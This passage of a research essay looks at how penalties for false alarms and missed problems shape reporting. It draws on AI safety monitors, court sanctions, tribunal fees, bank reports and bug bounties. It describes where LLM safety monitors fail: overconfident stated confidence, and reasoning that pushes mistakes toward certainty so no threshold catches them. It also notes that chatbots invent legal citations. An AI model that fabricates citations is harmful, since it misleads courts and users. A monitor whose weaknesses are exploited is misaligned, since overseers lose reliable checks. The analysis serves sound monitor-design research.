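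Training a model on the quality of the decisions its predictions lead to has worked well in planning problems. *Data Analytics in Operations Management* (2019) describes a method of this kind, by Elmachtoub and Grigas, that outperformed ordinary training on problems such as finding the shortest route and choosing investments. For instance, when a model predicts travel times, large errors can be harmless on roads that no sensible route would use. Schutte, Berden and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning through Cost-Sensitive Regression*, call such methods effective but note that they often have to solve the planning problem repeatedly during training.

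This suggests that weighting errors in training is most useful when a model can't be accurate everywhere and the developer knows which errors are harmless. It is less useful for a yes-or-no monitor with reliable probabilities.

### What a language model's probability means

The classifiers in the image experiments output a probability for every case, but a language model may write a comment, refuse a request or stop a task without giving one. If a monitor answers "safe" or "unsafe," a developer can still read the probability that the model assigned to each word before answering (the token probability). The developer can also ask the model how confident it is. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, notes that for many deployed models, stated confidence is the only measure available to outsiders.

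Applying a threshold to a model's stated confidence can help even when the model doesn't act on that confidence itself. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models very difficult exam questions and told them the penalty for a wrong answer. The models rarely declined to answer, even at high penalties, like those in *Honesty over Accuracy*. Wang and colleagues then used the threshold formula to discard answers whose stated confidence was too low. For penalties of 10 or more, this improved every model's average score, for example from −0.52 to −0.17 for Gemini 3 Flash and from −0.69 to almost zero for GPT-5 nano.

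But all ten scores were still negative, so a model that never answered would have done better. The stated confidence was far too high. GPT-4.1 mini's confidence averaged 91%, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 84 percentage points.

A developer with known examples can work around overconfidence by choosing the threshold that gives an acceptable number of false alarms, whatever the confidence figures say. The figures then only need to be higher for real problems than for harmless cases. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, tested this on models that detect unsafe text. They set each threshold so that the model flagged at most 1% of harmless cases, and measured its recall. These are the averages for one model, QwQ-32B, across nine sets of examples:

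| Source of the score | Recall without written reasoning | Recall with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Without written reasoning, stated confidence gave zero recall on five of the nine sets. Chegini and colleagues attribute this to models using too few different values. If a model gives its highest score to 3% of harmless cases, an operator who wants a false-positive rate of at most 1% would have to set a threshold that flags nothing.

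Written reasoning causes a different problem for token probabilities. In one example, a model gave a harmless message a 9% chance of being unsafe before it reasoned and 99% afterwards. Reasoning generally made the models more accurate, but it also pushed the probabilities for their mistakes toward certainty, where no threshold could separate the mistakes from correct flags. At the same 1% limit, a safety classifier based on Llama 3 8B had 40.0% recall without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

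In tests on detecting false statements, averaging the scores with and without reasoning usually matched or beat the better of the two. On one dataset, recall was 79.2% with the average, 70.6% with reasoning alone and 26.6% without reasoning. When QwQ-32B was detecting unsafe text with reasoning, telling it to flag only if it was at least 90% certain raised its recall from 21.5% to 40.1% on one dataset, but it still did worse overall than it did without reasoning.

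Stated confidence may also measure something other than the chance of being right. Kumaran asked models a question, recorded their confidence, and later asked whether they wanted to give their answer to a user or say "I don't know." In four models that didn't use written reasoning, stated confidence usually predicted this later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Given one correct and one wrong answer, stated confidence ranked the correct one higher only 51–68% of the time, compared with 62–80% for token probabilities and 50% for chance. On one set of questions, Gemma 4 31B stated a confidence of 100 more than 98% of the time, and no threshold could separate those answers from one another.

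If the same is true of monitors, raising a threshold on stated confidence will keep the flags the model is most likely to stand by, including some confident mistakes. A developer who can see token probabilities should therefore try those before stated confidence. Training with the Brier score can also improve stated confidence, as Damani and colleagues showed, though less reliably on unfamiliar questions. The threshold would also be adjustable if a model followed a penalty stated in its instructions, but the model that Reinforced Hesitation trained to do this mostly ignored changes to the penalty.

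A code reviewer that writes free text doesn't produce a single word whose probability measures how likely a bug is to be real, which is one reason to steer it with written guidelines. But a developer could have a second model estimate the chance that each drafted comment is correct, and publish only those above a threshold. A threshold is harder to apply to an agent that acts, because its probability of choosing a command measures how likely it is to run the command, not how likely the command is to do harm. The developer would have to get a separate estimate of the risk of harm before the command runs, and have ordinary software apply the threshold. Even then, the threshold can only stop commands that somebody thought to check. Autor and colleagues also leave out tasks in which one decision changes the next.

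## What sanctions and fees did to court filings

Courts and legislatures have several times tried to discourage weak lawsuits, either by fining people for groundless filings or by charging a fee to file. These attempts show how people respond to real penalties over many years. But a lawsuit that nobody brought leaves no record, so researchers can't examine it the way they can examine the cases a model left unflagged in the training experiments.

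### Mandatory sanctions

Under *Rule 11. Signing Pleadings, Motions, and Other Papers* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who files a paper in a US federal civil case certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry. They also certify that they have no improper purpose such as harassment, that their legal arguments are not frivolous, and that their factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will after further investigation. Before 1983, judges could discipline lawyers under the rule only for willful violations, and they rarely did. According to a count of published decisions that Kritzer and Zemans cite in *Local Legal Culture and the Control of Litigation*, judges imposed sanctions in only three cases between 1938 and 1976.

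In 1983 the committee that drafts the rules replaced the test of good faith with a stricter test of reasonableness and required judges to impose a sanction whenever they found a violation. The committee explained that the old rule had not deterred abuse and that judges were reluctant to punish lawyers. It also told judges to avoid hindsight and ask what was reasonable to believe when the lawyer signed the paper. The aim was to penalize meritless filings but not reasonable ones that proved wrong.

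Judges imposed sanctions in 379 published cases between 1983 and 1989. Kritzer and Zemans write that the rule was changed to deter frivolous cases without anyone first checking whether they were common.

Published decisions are a poor guide to how often sanctions came up, since most rulings are never published. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, gives better figures in *Special issue on Rule 11* (1991). Its researchers searched the dockets of five districts, covering 55,328 cases, and found 980 in which an opponent sought sanctions or a judge considered them unprompted. Allowing for cases still in progress, they estimated that this would happen in 2% to 3% of all cases.

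Judges ruled on 769 of these requests and imposed sanctions in 205 rulings, or 27%. That is about one sanction for every 270 cases on the dockets. Most sanctions were orders to pay some of the opponent's legal fees. The median payment was lowest in Eastern Michigan, at $1,000, and highest in the District of Columbia, at $3,776. The largest single payment was $50,000.

| Target | Requests for sanctions | Sanctions imposed | Share of rulings that imposed sanctions (range across districts) |
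|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's side | 747 | 153 | 27–36% |
| Defendant's side | 467 | 41 | 5–23% |
| Other | 50 | 11 | – |

The rule applied equally to groundless claims by plaintiffs and groundless denials by defendants, but 75% of sanctions fell on the plaintiff's side. The complaint, the paper that starts a lawsuit, was the main target of 34% to 54% of requests for sanctions, while the defendant's answer was the main target of only 4% or 5%. Judges were not necessarily unfair, since plaintiffs may have filed more groundless papers. Still, a penalty written to cover both kinds of error can fall mostly on the people who raise problems.

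### Civil rights cases

Critics argued that Rule 11 hit civil rights plaintiffs hardest. The center's figures partly support them. In four of the five districts, Rule 11 came up about twice as often in civil rights cases as in contract cases. But when judges ruled on requests to sanction civil rights plaintiffs who had lawyers, or their lawyers, they imposed sanctions less often than when they ruled on requests against everyone else.

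| District | Civil rights cases with Rule 11 activity | Contract cases with Rule 11 activity | Rulings imposing sanctions: civil rights plaintiffs with lawyers | Rulings imposing sanctions: everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 6.9% | 3.4% | 7% | 28% |
| District of Columbia | 3.6% | 3.5% | 12% | 22% |
| Northern Georgia | 5.6% | 2.6% | 17% | 28% |
| Eastern Michigan | 6.3% | 2.4% | 26% | 32% |
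| Western Texas | 6.7% | 3.4% | 23% | 33% |

Between 74% and 93% of rulings on requests to sanction civil rights lawyers went in their side's favor, perhaps because judges were protecting them or because opponents made weaker requests against them. But the lawyers had usually had to defend themselves first, and counting only the sanctions that judges imposed would miss this burden.

Thomas Willging, a researcher at the center, also read the file of every civil rights case in the five districts that had led to sanctions. He concluded that judges had not punished any good-faith argument for changing the law. In most cases, the lawyers had ignored or not known about earlier decisions that went against their claims. In one typical case, a man sued police who had entered his apartment after an anonymous caller reported that a woman was being beaten there. The judge ordered him and his lawyer to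 pay $6,000, then lifted the order against the lawyer to avoid discouraging others from taking civil rights cases. Willging's conclusion is one reader's judgment of the files, and it covers only claims that somebody filed.

### Errors in the penalty itself

Judges applied the rule very differently. In Arizona, one judge imposed sanctions in none of their rulings, another in 11% and a third in 57%. Differences between their cases might explain some of this, but a lawyer's risk evidently also depended on which judge was assigned.

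Appeal courts found that some sanctions were mistakes. Among published appeal decisions from 1984 to 1989, 108 upheld a sanction and 69 reversed one. Published decisions exaggerate the error rate, since courts are more likely to publish a reversal. In about 13 of the reversals, the appeal court found that the underlying claim or defense was right, so the lawyer had been penalized for the equivalent of a correct flag. In economic models of court error, this kind of mistake makes heavy penalties dangerous.

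Mandatory sanctions also produced a new kind of false alarm, the groundless request for sanctions. A lawyer who accused an opponent of violating the rule could recover legal fees if the accusation succeeded. The Federal Judicial Center's *Rule 11*, the full report on the same research, adds that 38% of judges thought at least half of all requests for sanctions were groundless. Half the judges who gave an opinion said that such requests usually made hostility between the lawyers worse. A developer that rewards the recipients of a model's flags for reporting false alarms should expect some of those reports to be false.

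Most judges nonetheless liked the rule. Of the 751 who received the center's questionnaire, 564 completed it, and about 80% of those with an opinion wanted to keep the rule unchanged. But few thought groundless suits were a serious problem, and 65% called the problem small or very small in cases with lawyers on both sides. Judges also preferred other remedies. Only 23% rated Rule 11 sanctions "very effective" at controlling groundless suits, compared with 51% for ruling promptly on requests to dismiss a case. Dismissing a bad claim quickly limits the harm it does and doesn't require a judge to decide whether anyone deserves punishment.

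### Claims that lawyers held back

The best evidence about deterred claims comes from asking lawyers. For *The Rule 11 Sanctioning Process* (1988), Willging interviewed 36 judges and 60 lawyers in eight districts and asked the lawyers whether fear of sanctions had ever stopped them or their clients from filing an arguably good case in federal court. Of the 55 who answered, 11 said yes. Four of them were sanctioned lawyers and seven were experienced federal litigators. None of the opposing lawyers in the sanctioned cases said yes.

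Willging then examined these 11 lawyers' accounts. Some had turned down cases mainly because they expected to lose, which lawyers paid only for winning have good reason to do even without sanctions. Others had taken their cases to state courts. He concluded that fear of sanctions had stopped a specific claim in at most three cases. In one, a lawyer wanted to challenge some handwriting, and the judge threatened sanctions if the challenge proved unsupported. The lawyer and client dropped it rather than risk $1,000.

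Another of Willging's cases shows how a penalty can suppress a claim that later turns out to be right. A judge sanctioned a lawyer who had asked the court to change state law. The lawyer was reluctant to appeal after the judge called the claim frivolous, and by the time the judge withdrew the sanction, the deadline for appealing the main decision had passed. The state's supreme court eventually changed the law in a different case, just as the lawyer had wanted.

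One experienced litigator said he used to make arguments that had a 30% chance of success, but the threshold was now about 45% for all cases. Polinsky and Rubinfeld's formula gives a rough idea of how large a penalty would have this effect. If a 30% chance is just enough to justify the work, the work costs 30% as much as a win brings in. The threshold rises to 45% if every loss also carries a penalty of about 27% of the value of a win, or $27,000 when a win is worth $100,000 to the lawyer.

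The actual risk was far smaller, since judges in the five districts imposed a sanction about once in every 270 cases, usually for a few thousand dollars. Damage to a lawyer's reputation may explain some of the difference, and the two percentages are only one person's estimate. But if the estimate is roughly right, fear of sanctions had a much larger effect than the fines themselves.

Kritzer and Zemans had a much larger sample. They used a survey from the spring of 1991 that went to 4,496 lawyers in 11 districts, and 3,358 replied. Their analysis covers the 2,421 who practiced mainly in one of those districts. These were the lawyers' experiences over the previous 12 months:

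| Experience in the past year | Share of lawyers |
|---|---|
| Worked on a case in which a judge imposed sanctions | 7.7% |
| Worked on a case with a formal request for sanctions, but no sanction | 23.3% |
| Heard or read a warning about Rule 11 in court | 23.6% |
| Discussed a possible violation with the other side outside court | 34.3% |
| Changed their conduct without any warning | 29.7% |
| Declined or discouraged a case mainly because of Rule 11 | 18.3% |

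More than twice as many lawyers had turned away or discouraged a case as had worked on one that led to sanctions. The 18.3% includes lawyers who advised a client to settle a case that would be hard to defend and lawyers who declined to represent someone for fear of sanctions, whatever the merits, so it doesn't measure how many good claims were lost. The committee had hoped for some of the changes in conduct, such as more research before filing.

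Lawyers did not turn away the most cases in the districts with the most sanctions. In Northern Mississippi, 29.2% of lawyers had declined or discouraged a case, although only 7.7% had worked on a case with sanctions. In Central California, the figures were 13.3% and 10.3%. This again suggests that lawyers were responding to their beliefs about the rule more than to their actual risk. A trained model should be less prone to this overreaction, because it learns from penalties it receives and not from stories about what happened to a colleague.

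None of these studies can show how many good claims the rule deterred. Case files contain only filed suits. Interviews and surveys rely on lawyers to judge the merit of cases they rejected, often before learning much about them. A lawyer who turned away a client may not know whether the client found another lawyer, went to a state court or gave up. Kritzer and Zemans also drew their sample of lawyers from federal court dockets, so it could easily have missed anyone who had stopped practicing in federal court because of Rule 11.

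### The 21-day withdrawal period

The 1983 version of the rule did not last. It proved so unworkable that by 1989 the committee had decided to consider changing it again (New York City Bar Association, 2023). The committee concluded that critics often exaggerated but had some good arguments. It agreed that the rule had burdened plaintiffs more than defendants and sometimes made trouble for people with new legal arguments, and that judges had relied too much on making one side pay the other's fees. Willging had found that large fee awards were the main cause of further disputes over sanctions, because they gave one side a reason to ask for sanctions and the other a reason to appeal.

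The committee was also concerned that the 1983 rule discouraged lawyers from withdrawing claims they had come to doubt. Dropping a weak claim could look like an admission that filing it had been a violation, so lawyers had a reason to keep defending it.

The 1993 version made four changes that bear on the design of penalties:

- Judges may impose a sanction for a violation but no longer have to.
- An opponent who wants sanctions must first send the request to the filer and wait 21 days. If the filer withdraws or corrects the challenged paper in that time, the opponent can't take the request to the judge.
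- A sanction can be no heavier than it needs to be to deter similar conduct, and any money should normally go to the court instead of the opponent.
- A filer may make a factual claim without having evidence yet, if the filer labels it as a claim that further investigation will probably support.

The withdrawal period, often called the "safe harbor," penalizes filers for standing by a mistake rather than for making one. It does not protect them when a judge raises the violation unprompted. The equivalent for a flagging model would be to let it retract a flag without penalty once someone points out a problem, and to penalize it for maintaining a flag it can no longer support. A flag that the model marks as unconfirmed is similar to a claim covered by the rule on labeled claims.

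A weakness of free withdrawal is that people can file anything and retract it if somebody objects. *Hindsight, Regret, & Safe Harbors* (2004) observes that, by standard economic reasoning, the 1993 changes should have led to more frivolous lawsuits.

Most judges didn't notice such an increase. *Report of a Survey Concerning Rule 11, Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (Shapard, Cort and colleagues, 1995) covers a survey of judges and trial lawyers for the Federal Judicial Center. Of the judges, 68% said the problem of groundless suits was the same as before the change, 14% said it was smaller and 9% said it was larger. Ten years later, *Report of a Survey of United States District Judges’ Experiences and Views* (Rauma and Willging, 2005) gave the replies of 278 of the 400 judges surveyed. Among those who had been judges before 1992, 25% said the problem had shrunk since the change and 7% said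 it had grown. Of these judges, 45% also said disputes about sanctions had become less common, while 5% said they had increased.

These answers are impressions, and they vary a lot between surveys. The share of judges who considered groundless suits at least a moderate problem was about 25% in the 1991 report, 40% in 1995 and 15% in 2005. Some of the fall after 1995 reflects newer judges, but even among judges appointed before 1992 the share was only 21% in 2005. We can safely conclude only that weakening the penalty did not increase groundless suits enough for judges to notice.

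A lawyer who withdraws a claim without sanction has still spent time on it and may have lost credibility with the judge, but an AI model that retracts a flag has no such losses. If its developer lets it retract flags without penalty, it would be sensible to add the small penalty for each flag that the economic models suggest.

By 2005, 87% of judges preferred the 1993 version to the alternatives. Only 5% wanted to return to the 1983 version, and 4% favored a bill in Congress that would have made sanctions mandatory again and abolished the withdrawal period. Lawyers had been more divided. Shapard and colleagues asked directly whether the rule should deter more bad filings at the expense of some good ones, or the reverse:

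| Preferred change (1995) | Judges | Plaintiffs' lawyers | Defendants' lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deter more groundless filings, even at the expense of some good ones | 32% | 11% | 37% |
| Leave the rule as it is | 52% | 41% | 37% |
| Protect good filings better, even if more groundless ones get through | 7% | 27% | 12% |
| Abolish the rule | 4% | 12% | 4% |

Defendants' lawyers have to answer groundless suits, while plaintiffs' lawyers meet people whose claims are never filed. Judges spend time on bad filings but rarely learn about the good claims that were never filed. Similarly, people who receive a model's flags see the false alarms but rarely learn about the valid flags it withheld, so a developer who consults only them will probably set the penalty for false alarms too high.

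### Tribunal fees in Britain

The success rate of the claims people still file can help show which claims a penalty deterred. Suppose people file 500 weak claims with a 10% chance of success and 500 strong ones with a 60% chance, so that 35% succeed overall. If a penalty deters 400 of the weak claims and none of the strong ones, the success rate rises to 52%. If it deters the same share of both, the rate stays at 35%. A success rate that doesn't rise therefore suggests that the penalty deters good claims along with bad ones. The Federal Judicial Center's studies can't provide this test because they counted requests for sanctions, not how often plaintiffs won.

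British employment tribunals hear claims such as unpaid wages, unfair dismissal and discrimination. They were free to use until July 2013, when the government introduced fees, partly to discourage weak claims. A simple claim cost £390 to take through to a hearing, and a more complicated one, such as unfair dismissal, cost £1,200. People with very low incomes and savings could apply for a reduction.

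The trade union UNISON challenged the fees. According to the UK Supreme Court's 2017 judgment in *R (UNISON) v Lord Chancellor*, the number of claims fell by about two-thirds and stayed down. The remaining claims also succeeded less often, and the government accepted that it had no basis for concluding that only stronger cases were going ahead. The court ruled that the fees were unlawful because they prevented access to justice. The government stopped charging them, and the number of individual claims more than doubled within a year.

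The fee discouraged small claims far more than weak ones, so it was bad at separating claims by strength. Suppose a worker is owed £500 and would get the £390 fee back from the employer after winning. The worker gains on average by bringing the claim only if the chance of winning is above 390/890, or 44%. For a £10,000 claim with the same fee, the threshold is under 4%. If there is only a 50% chance that a losing employer actually pays, the threshold for the £500 claim rises to 88%, and many workers with good cases would do better to give up.

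The calculation also assumes that the worker has £390 to spare. A worker who doesn't can't bring even a claim that is certain to win, and the Supreme Court gave great weight to this. A model can't run out of money, but the problem with small claims still applies. A fixed penalty for every flag will stop a model from reporting minor problems, even at full confidence. That is reasonable if the penalty matches the value of the reader's time, but not if the developer sets it higher to discourage guessing.

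The success-rate test is imperfect because, from 2014, workers had to contact a free conciliation service before bringing a claim. This may have settled some strong claims early and left weaker ones for the tribunals. But the number of claims had already collapsed by then, and it recovered after the fees ended even though the conciliation requirement remained.

### Prisoners' lawsuits

In 1996 the US Congress made it harder for prisoners to sue in federal court. The Prison Litigation Reform Act requires them to complete their prison's own complaint procedure first. Courts could previously waive the filing fee for prisoners who couldn't afford it, but the Act requires these prisoners to pay it in installments. After courts have dismissed three of a prisoner's suits as frivolous, malicious or legally inadequate, the prisoner must pay the whole fee in advance for any further suit, unless in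 imminent danger of serious physical injury.

In *Inmate Litigation* (2003), law professor Margo Schlanger compared the years before and after the act. In 1995, prisoners filed about 40,000 federal suits, nearly a fifth of all federal civil cases, and fewer than 15% of their suits succeeded. Over the next five years or so, filings fell by 43% while the number of people in prisons and jails grew by 23%, a drop of about 54% in filings per prisoner.

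Suits succeeded less often after the act, even though so many had failed before it that the success rate had plenty of room to rise. Schlanger found that courts dismissed a larger share of the remaining cases and that fewer of them settled. She concluded that the act had made even good cases harder to bring and to win.

Besides discouraging people from suing, the act gave courts new reasons to dismiss a suit, which complicates the test. A prisoner with a good claim could now lose by missing a deadline in the prison's complaint procedure. The success rate could therefore have fallen even if the act had deterred mostly weak claims. The figures do rule out the simple success story, in which the bad suits disappear and the better ones go on to win.

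A similar problem can arise when a developer requires each flag to follow a set format or include a particular test result. If graders reject correct flags for breaking these rules, measured precision will fall even though the model's judgment hasn't changed. If the graders' decisions feed into the reward, the model will also learn to stop flagging problems that are hard to document. The developer can distinguish correct flags that broke the rules from false alarms by having someone check the rejected flags on their merits, which courts generally don't do after dismissing a case on procedural grounds.

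The three-dismissal rule is closer to a penalty for meritless flags, because losing at trial doesn't count as a strike. But it penalizes the prisoner's next suit, which may have merit. The exception for imminent danger limits this damage for only one kind of harm. A developer who limits a model's flags after a run of bad ones would need a similar exception for the problems that would be worst to miss.

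### Invented citations

AI chatbots can cite court decisions that don't exist, and some lawyers have filed these citations without checking them, which has given courts a new kind of groundless filing. In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 under Rule 11 for citing invented decisions. The case received worldwide publicity.

Penalties then became heavier. In May 2025, a court-appointed official in California ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000 after nearly relying on made-up cases cited in their brief. In July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case and referred them to the state bar, reasoning that fines and public embarrassment were evidently not deterring others.

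Invented citations did not become less common in 2025. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions worldwide that deal with invented citations. It listed about 120 in May 2025 and more than 600 by the end of the year. The count doesn't prove that sanctions had no effect. Many more people were using chatbots for legal documents, and judges and opponents had learned to look for the problem, so the number of decisions could rise even if each user became more careful. Many of the filings also came from people without lawyers, who may never have heard of the earlier cases.

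Anyone can check whether a cited decision exists, so a penalty for invented citations is unlikely to punish a reasonable mistake, and filers can avoid it by checking. But the penalty gives them a reason to check only if they think they might be wrong. A lawyer who believes there is a 1% chance that a brief contains an invented citation would put the expected loss from a $5,000 fine at $50, which may be less than an hour of the lawyer's time is worth. If the true chance is 20%, the expected loss is $1,000, but the lawyer doesn't know that.

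Litigators in the 1980s seem to have overestimated their risk of sanctions, and many chatbot users underestimate theirs. Training can change a model's behavior even if the model doesn't detect its own errors or predict the penalty. If the grader looks up every citation and subtracts points for each invented one, training makes invented citations less likely.

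## Reporting systems that punish silence, bad reports or neither

People who bring a claim in court may have to pay filing fees or face sanctions. Banks and teachers can be penalized for saying nothing, while pilots can report their own mistakes with little fear of punishment. Depending on the system, a penalty may follow one error, a pattern of errors or bad faith.

| System | What can lead to a penalty | What the rules excuse |
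|---|---|---|
| Bank reports (US) | Failing to report; the largest fines follow widespread failures | Reports that prove wrong |
| Child-abuse reports (US) | Usually, a professional knowingly staying silent | Mistaken reports made in good faith |
| Bug reports on HackerOne | Each invalid report loses points; limits follow a low total or average | Reports that are useful but need no fix, and reports the sender withdraws |
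| Notices to online platforms (EU) | Frequent notices that are obviously unfounded, after a warning | Occasional errors and arguable notices |
| Aviation safety reports (US) | A deliberate violation, a crime, an accident or a recent earlier violation removes the protection | Accidental violations reported within ten days |

### Suspicious transactions

An American bank must report any transaction of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from a crime. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. Federal law protects banks from lawsuits over these reports, and a false alarm takes staff time but brings no fine.

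A bank can break the law by missing a single report. But guidance tells bank examiners not to criticize a bank for a missed report if it followed its own procedures, unless the failure was significant or the bank acted in bad faith. *Where Dirty Money Stops*, a summary of FinCEN's annual report by the law firm OlarteMoure, puts civil penalties in fiscal 2025 at over $1.3 billion. Almost all of that was one penalty against TD Bank, which had left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for more than six years, according to the Justice Department.

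For most banks, the pressure comes from routine inspections. RegReport's *Smaller banks pay more for BSA compliance, report finds* (2020) gives figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Each year from 2015 to 2018, examiners cited about 23% of the banks they supervised for violating the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires these reports and imposes several other duties. Only a small percentage of the violations involved weaknesses that could require formal enforcement.

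In 1997, banks, savings associations and credit unions filed about 81,000 reports. In 2025 they filed 2.19 million, 27 times as many, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). Takáts's model predicts excessive reporting when banks fear fines for failing to report. But electronic payments and online fraud also grew greatly over that period, and banks began screening transactions with software, so the increase alone doesn't show that the additional reports were worthless.

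Some reports express no suspicion. Banks have had to report on customers in the marijuana trade because federal law banned the trade even where states allowed it. About 80% of these reports record only that the customer is a marijuana business, according to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025). Banks label them "marijuana limited," so investigators can at least set them aside.

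The number of useful reports is hard to estimate. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies largely don't record how they use the reports, so FinCEN can't tell banks which ones helped. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed them in 2018 and found that a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. That figure probably understates how often reports are used, since investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank.

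Suspicious activity reports look much better when investigations are counted. In nearly 80% of the tax service's criminal investigations, a main subject had links to such reports, according to Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*. Both figures can be right, because the 4% is closer to precision and the 80% is closer to recall.

Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 whether or not they suspect anything, and these reports show the same contrast. Agencies accessed only about 5.4% of them from 2014 to 2023, according to GAO figures in RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). Yet 66.8% of the tax service's investigations had a main subject with links to such a report. A link doesn't mean the report helped the case, so these percentages are generous measures of usefulness.

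Recent reforms have made it safer to stay silent about weak suspicions. In October 2025, FinCEN and the bank regulators told banks that they don't have to document a decision not to report, and that a cash transaction close to $10,000 isn't suspicious by itself. In Britain, a bank that suspects a customer's money is criminal may need official permission to handle it. Banks can often go ahead without asking if the amount is below a threshold, which the government raised from £250 to £1,000 in 2023 and to £3,000 in 2025. These changes are too recent to show whether banks will now send fewer useless reports or miss more laundering.

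The American system punishes patterns of misses much more heavily than single misses, and the number of reports still grew 27-fold. Forgiving an occasional miss evidently doesn't prevent over-reporting if false alarms carry no penalty and an inspector may question any decision not to report. A flagging model's developer could create the same incentive to over-report by auditing only the cases the model didn't flag.

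### Suspected child abuse

American states require certain professionals, such as teachers and doctors, to report suspected child abuse, and some states extend the duty to every adult. In most states, a professional who knowingly fails to report commits a minor crime. People who report in good faith are not liable if they turn out to be wrong, but many states prosecute those who knowingly make false reports. A single failure to report or a single false report can therefore be punished, but usually only if it was deliberate.

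Requiring every adult to report suspected abuse doesn't seem to identify more abused children. *Universal mandatory reporting policies and the odds of identifying child physical abuse* (Ho, Gross and Bettencourt, 2017) compared states with and without this requirement, using records of 204,414 children reported for physical abuse in 2013. The requirement was not correlated with identifying more children at risk, according to *Preventing Child Abuse*, a summary from Penn LDI at the University of Pennsylvania.

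Researchers at Child Trends, a nonprofit, examined reports of neglect in fiscal 2019. They measured accuracy by the share of investigated reports that investigators confirmed, and found that reporting rules overall did not promote accurate detection.

Both studies compare states at one point in time, and states that adopt a universal duty may differ in other ways. ProPublica's *How Mandatory Reporting Punishes Poor Families* (2023) compared Pennsylvania before and after it widened its reporting duties and increased the penalties for failing to report. The state made these changes after a jury convicted Jerry Sandusky, a former university football coach, of sexually abusing boys. In the five years after the changes, agencies investigated thousands more children as possible victims of sexual abuse than in the five years before, but the number of confirmed allegations didn't rise.

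The scandal also made people in Pennsylvania more alert to abuse, and the state broadened its legal definition, which should if anything have increased the number of confirmed cases. The additional reports may have come mostly from people with weak grounds for suspicion. Some may also have been correct, but overloaded investigators confirmed a smaller share of the good reports. It's impossible to tell from the figures which happened, because investigators may not find enough evidence to confirm a true report.

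None of these results isolates the effect of the penalty. Martinez and Ball of Child Trends say little is known about how well the reporting rules work, including the penalties for silence. But the results suggest a test for a developer who tells a model to flag more kinds of problems. If flags increase but confirmed problems don't, the developer should check whether the new flags are weak or whether reviewers no longer have time to examine them properly.

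### Points for bug hunters

Many companies pay outside researchers, often called white-hat hackers, to report security flaws in their software. These programs are called bug bounties. A hacker who sends a wrong report earns nothing but also loses nothing, so platforms that run bounties for many companies have added penalties. HackerOne's *Reputation* sets out how one large platform awards points, depending on how the company closes each report:

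| Outcome | Points |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | +7 |
| Informative (useful, but nothing to fix as a security flaw) | 0 |
| Withdrawn by the hacker as not applicable | 0 |
| Not applicable | −5 |
| Spam | −10 |

The outcomes roughly correspond to a reasonable mistake, a meritless report and a report made in bad faith. Being able to withdraw a report without penalty resembles the 21-day period under Rule 11. A new account starts with 100 points and bounties add more, so one bad report makes little difference. A hacker whose reputation falls can send only a limited number of reports in a given period.

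Companies can also require a minimum average score per report, which the platform calls Signal. As HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* explains, the platform calculates it only for hackers with more than three closed reports, and leaves out informative and duplicate ones. Node.js, an open-source project whose software runs JavaScript programs, requires a Signal of at least 1.0. If a hacker's counted reports are all either confirmed or not applicable, and a share $s$ is confirmed, the hacker qualifies when

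$$7s - 5(1-s) \ge 1, \quad \text{or} \quad s \ge 0.5$$

A hacker with ten confirmed reports could therefore send ten bad ones and still qualify. This allows hackers to report a serious flaw on weak evidence, which a heavy penalty for each error would discourage, but it also allows ten careless reports.

Judging by patterns is unreliable when there are only a few reports. A hacker who is right 60% of the time has an 18% chance of being right at most once in four reports, which would put the average below the limit of 1.0. After 100 reports, the chance of being below it is about 2%. A developer can test a model on thousands of cases, and can therefore measure its error rate much more precisely than a platform can measure a new hacker's.

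HackerOne's rules seem to have reduced bad reports. In *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016) cite the company's own figures showing that the share of invalid reports fell from 54% to about 25% after it introduced measures that included Signal requirements and limits on the number of reports. But those figures don't show how much each measure contributed, or how many real flaws hackers found and decided not to report.

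Laszka and colleagues also built an economic model of these rules, in which hackers divide their time between looking for flaws and checking what they found. If the company pays for valid reports and does nothing about invalid ones, hackers in the model never check their findings, because checking takes time and doesn't increase their pay.

Suppose only 20 of a hacker's 100 findings are valid, and the program requires half of all reports to be valid. The hacker has to check 75 findings, which on average eliminates 60 of the 80 invalid ones and leaves 20 valid and 20 invalid reports. A hacker who checks quickly will stop there, even though checking the other 25 would save the company time. One who checks slowly may give up on the program.

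A deduction for each invalid report works differently because each hacker can keep checking for as long as it pays. In a simulation with one fast and one slow type of hacker, the deduction raised the company's net benefit by up to 52%, the accuracy requirement by up to 31%, and a cap on the number of reports by up to 13%. The cap was the easiest to get wrong. If the bounty was too low, none of these rules helped, and a strict one could drive hackers away.

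This favors a small penalty for each error over a rule about patterns, but the model assumes that hackers always submit findings they haven't checked, even if the deduction makes this unprofitable. They could discard those findings instead. If the bounty is $500 and 20% of unchecked findings are real, submitting one earns an average of $100 before any deduction for false reports. A deduction above $125 per false report would then make it more profitable to discard all unchecked findings, including the 20% that are real.

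### The curl project and AI-written reports

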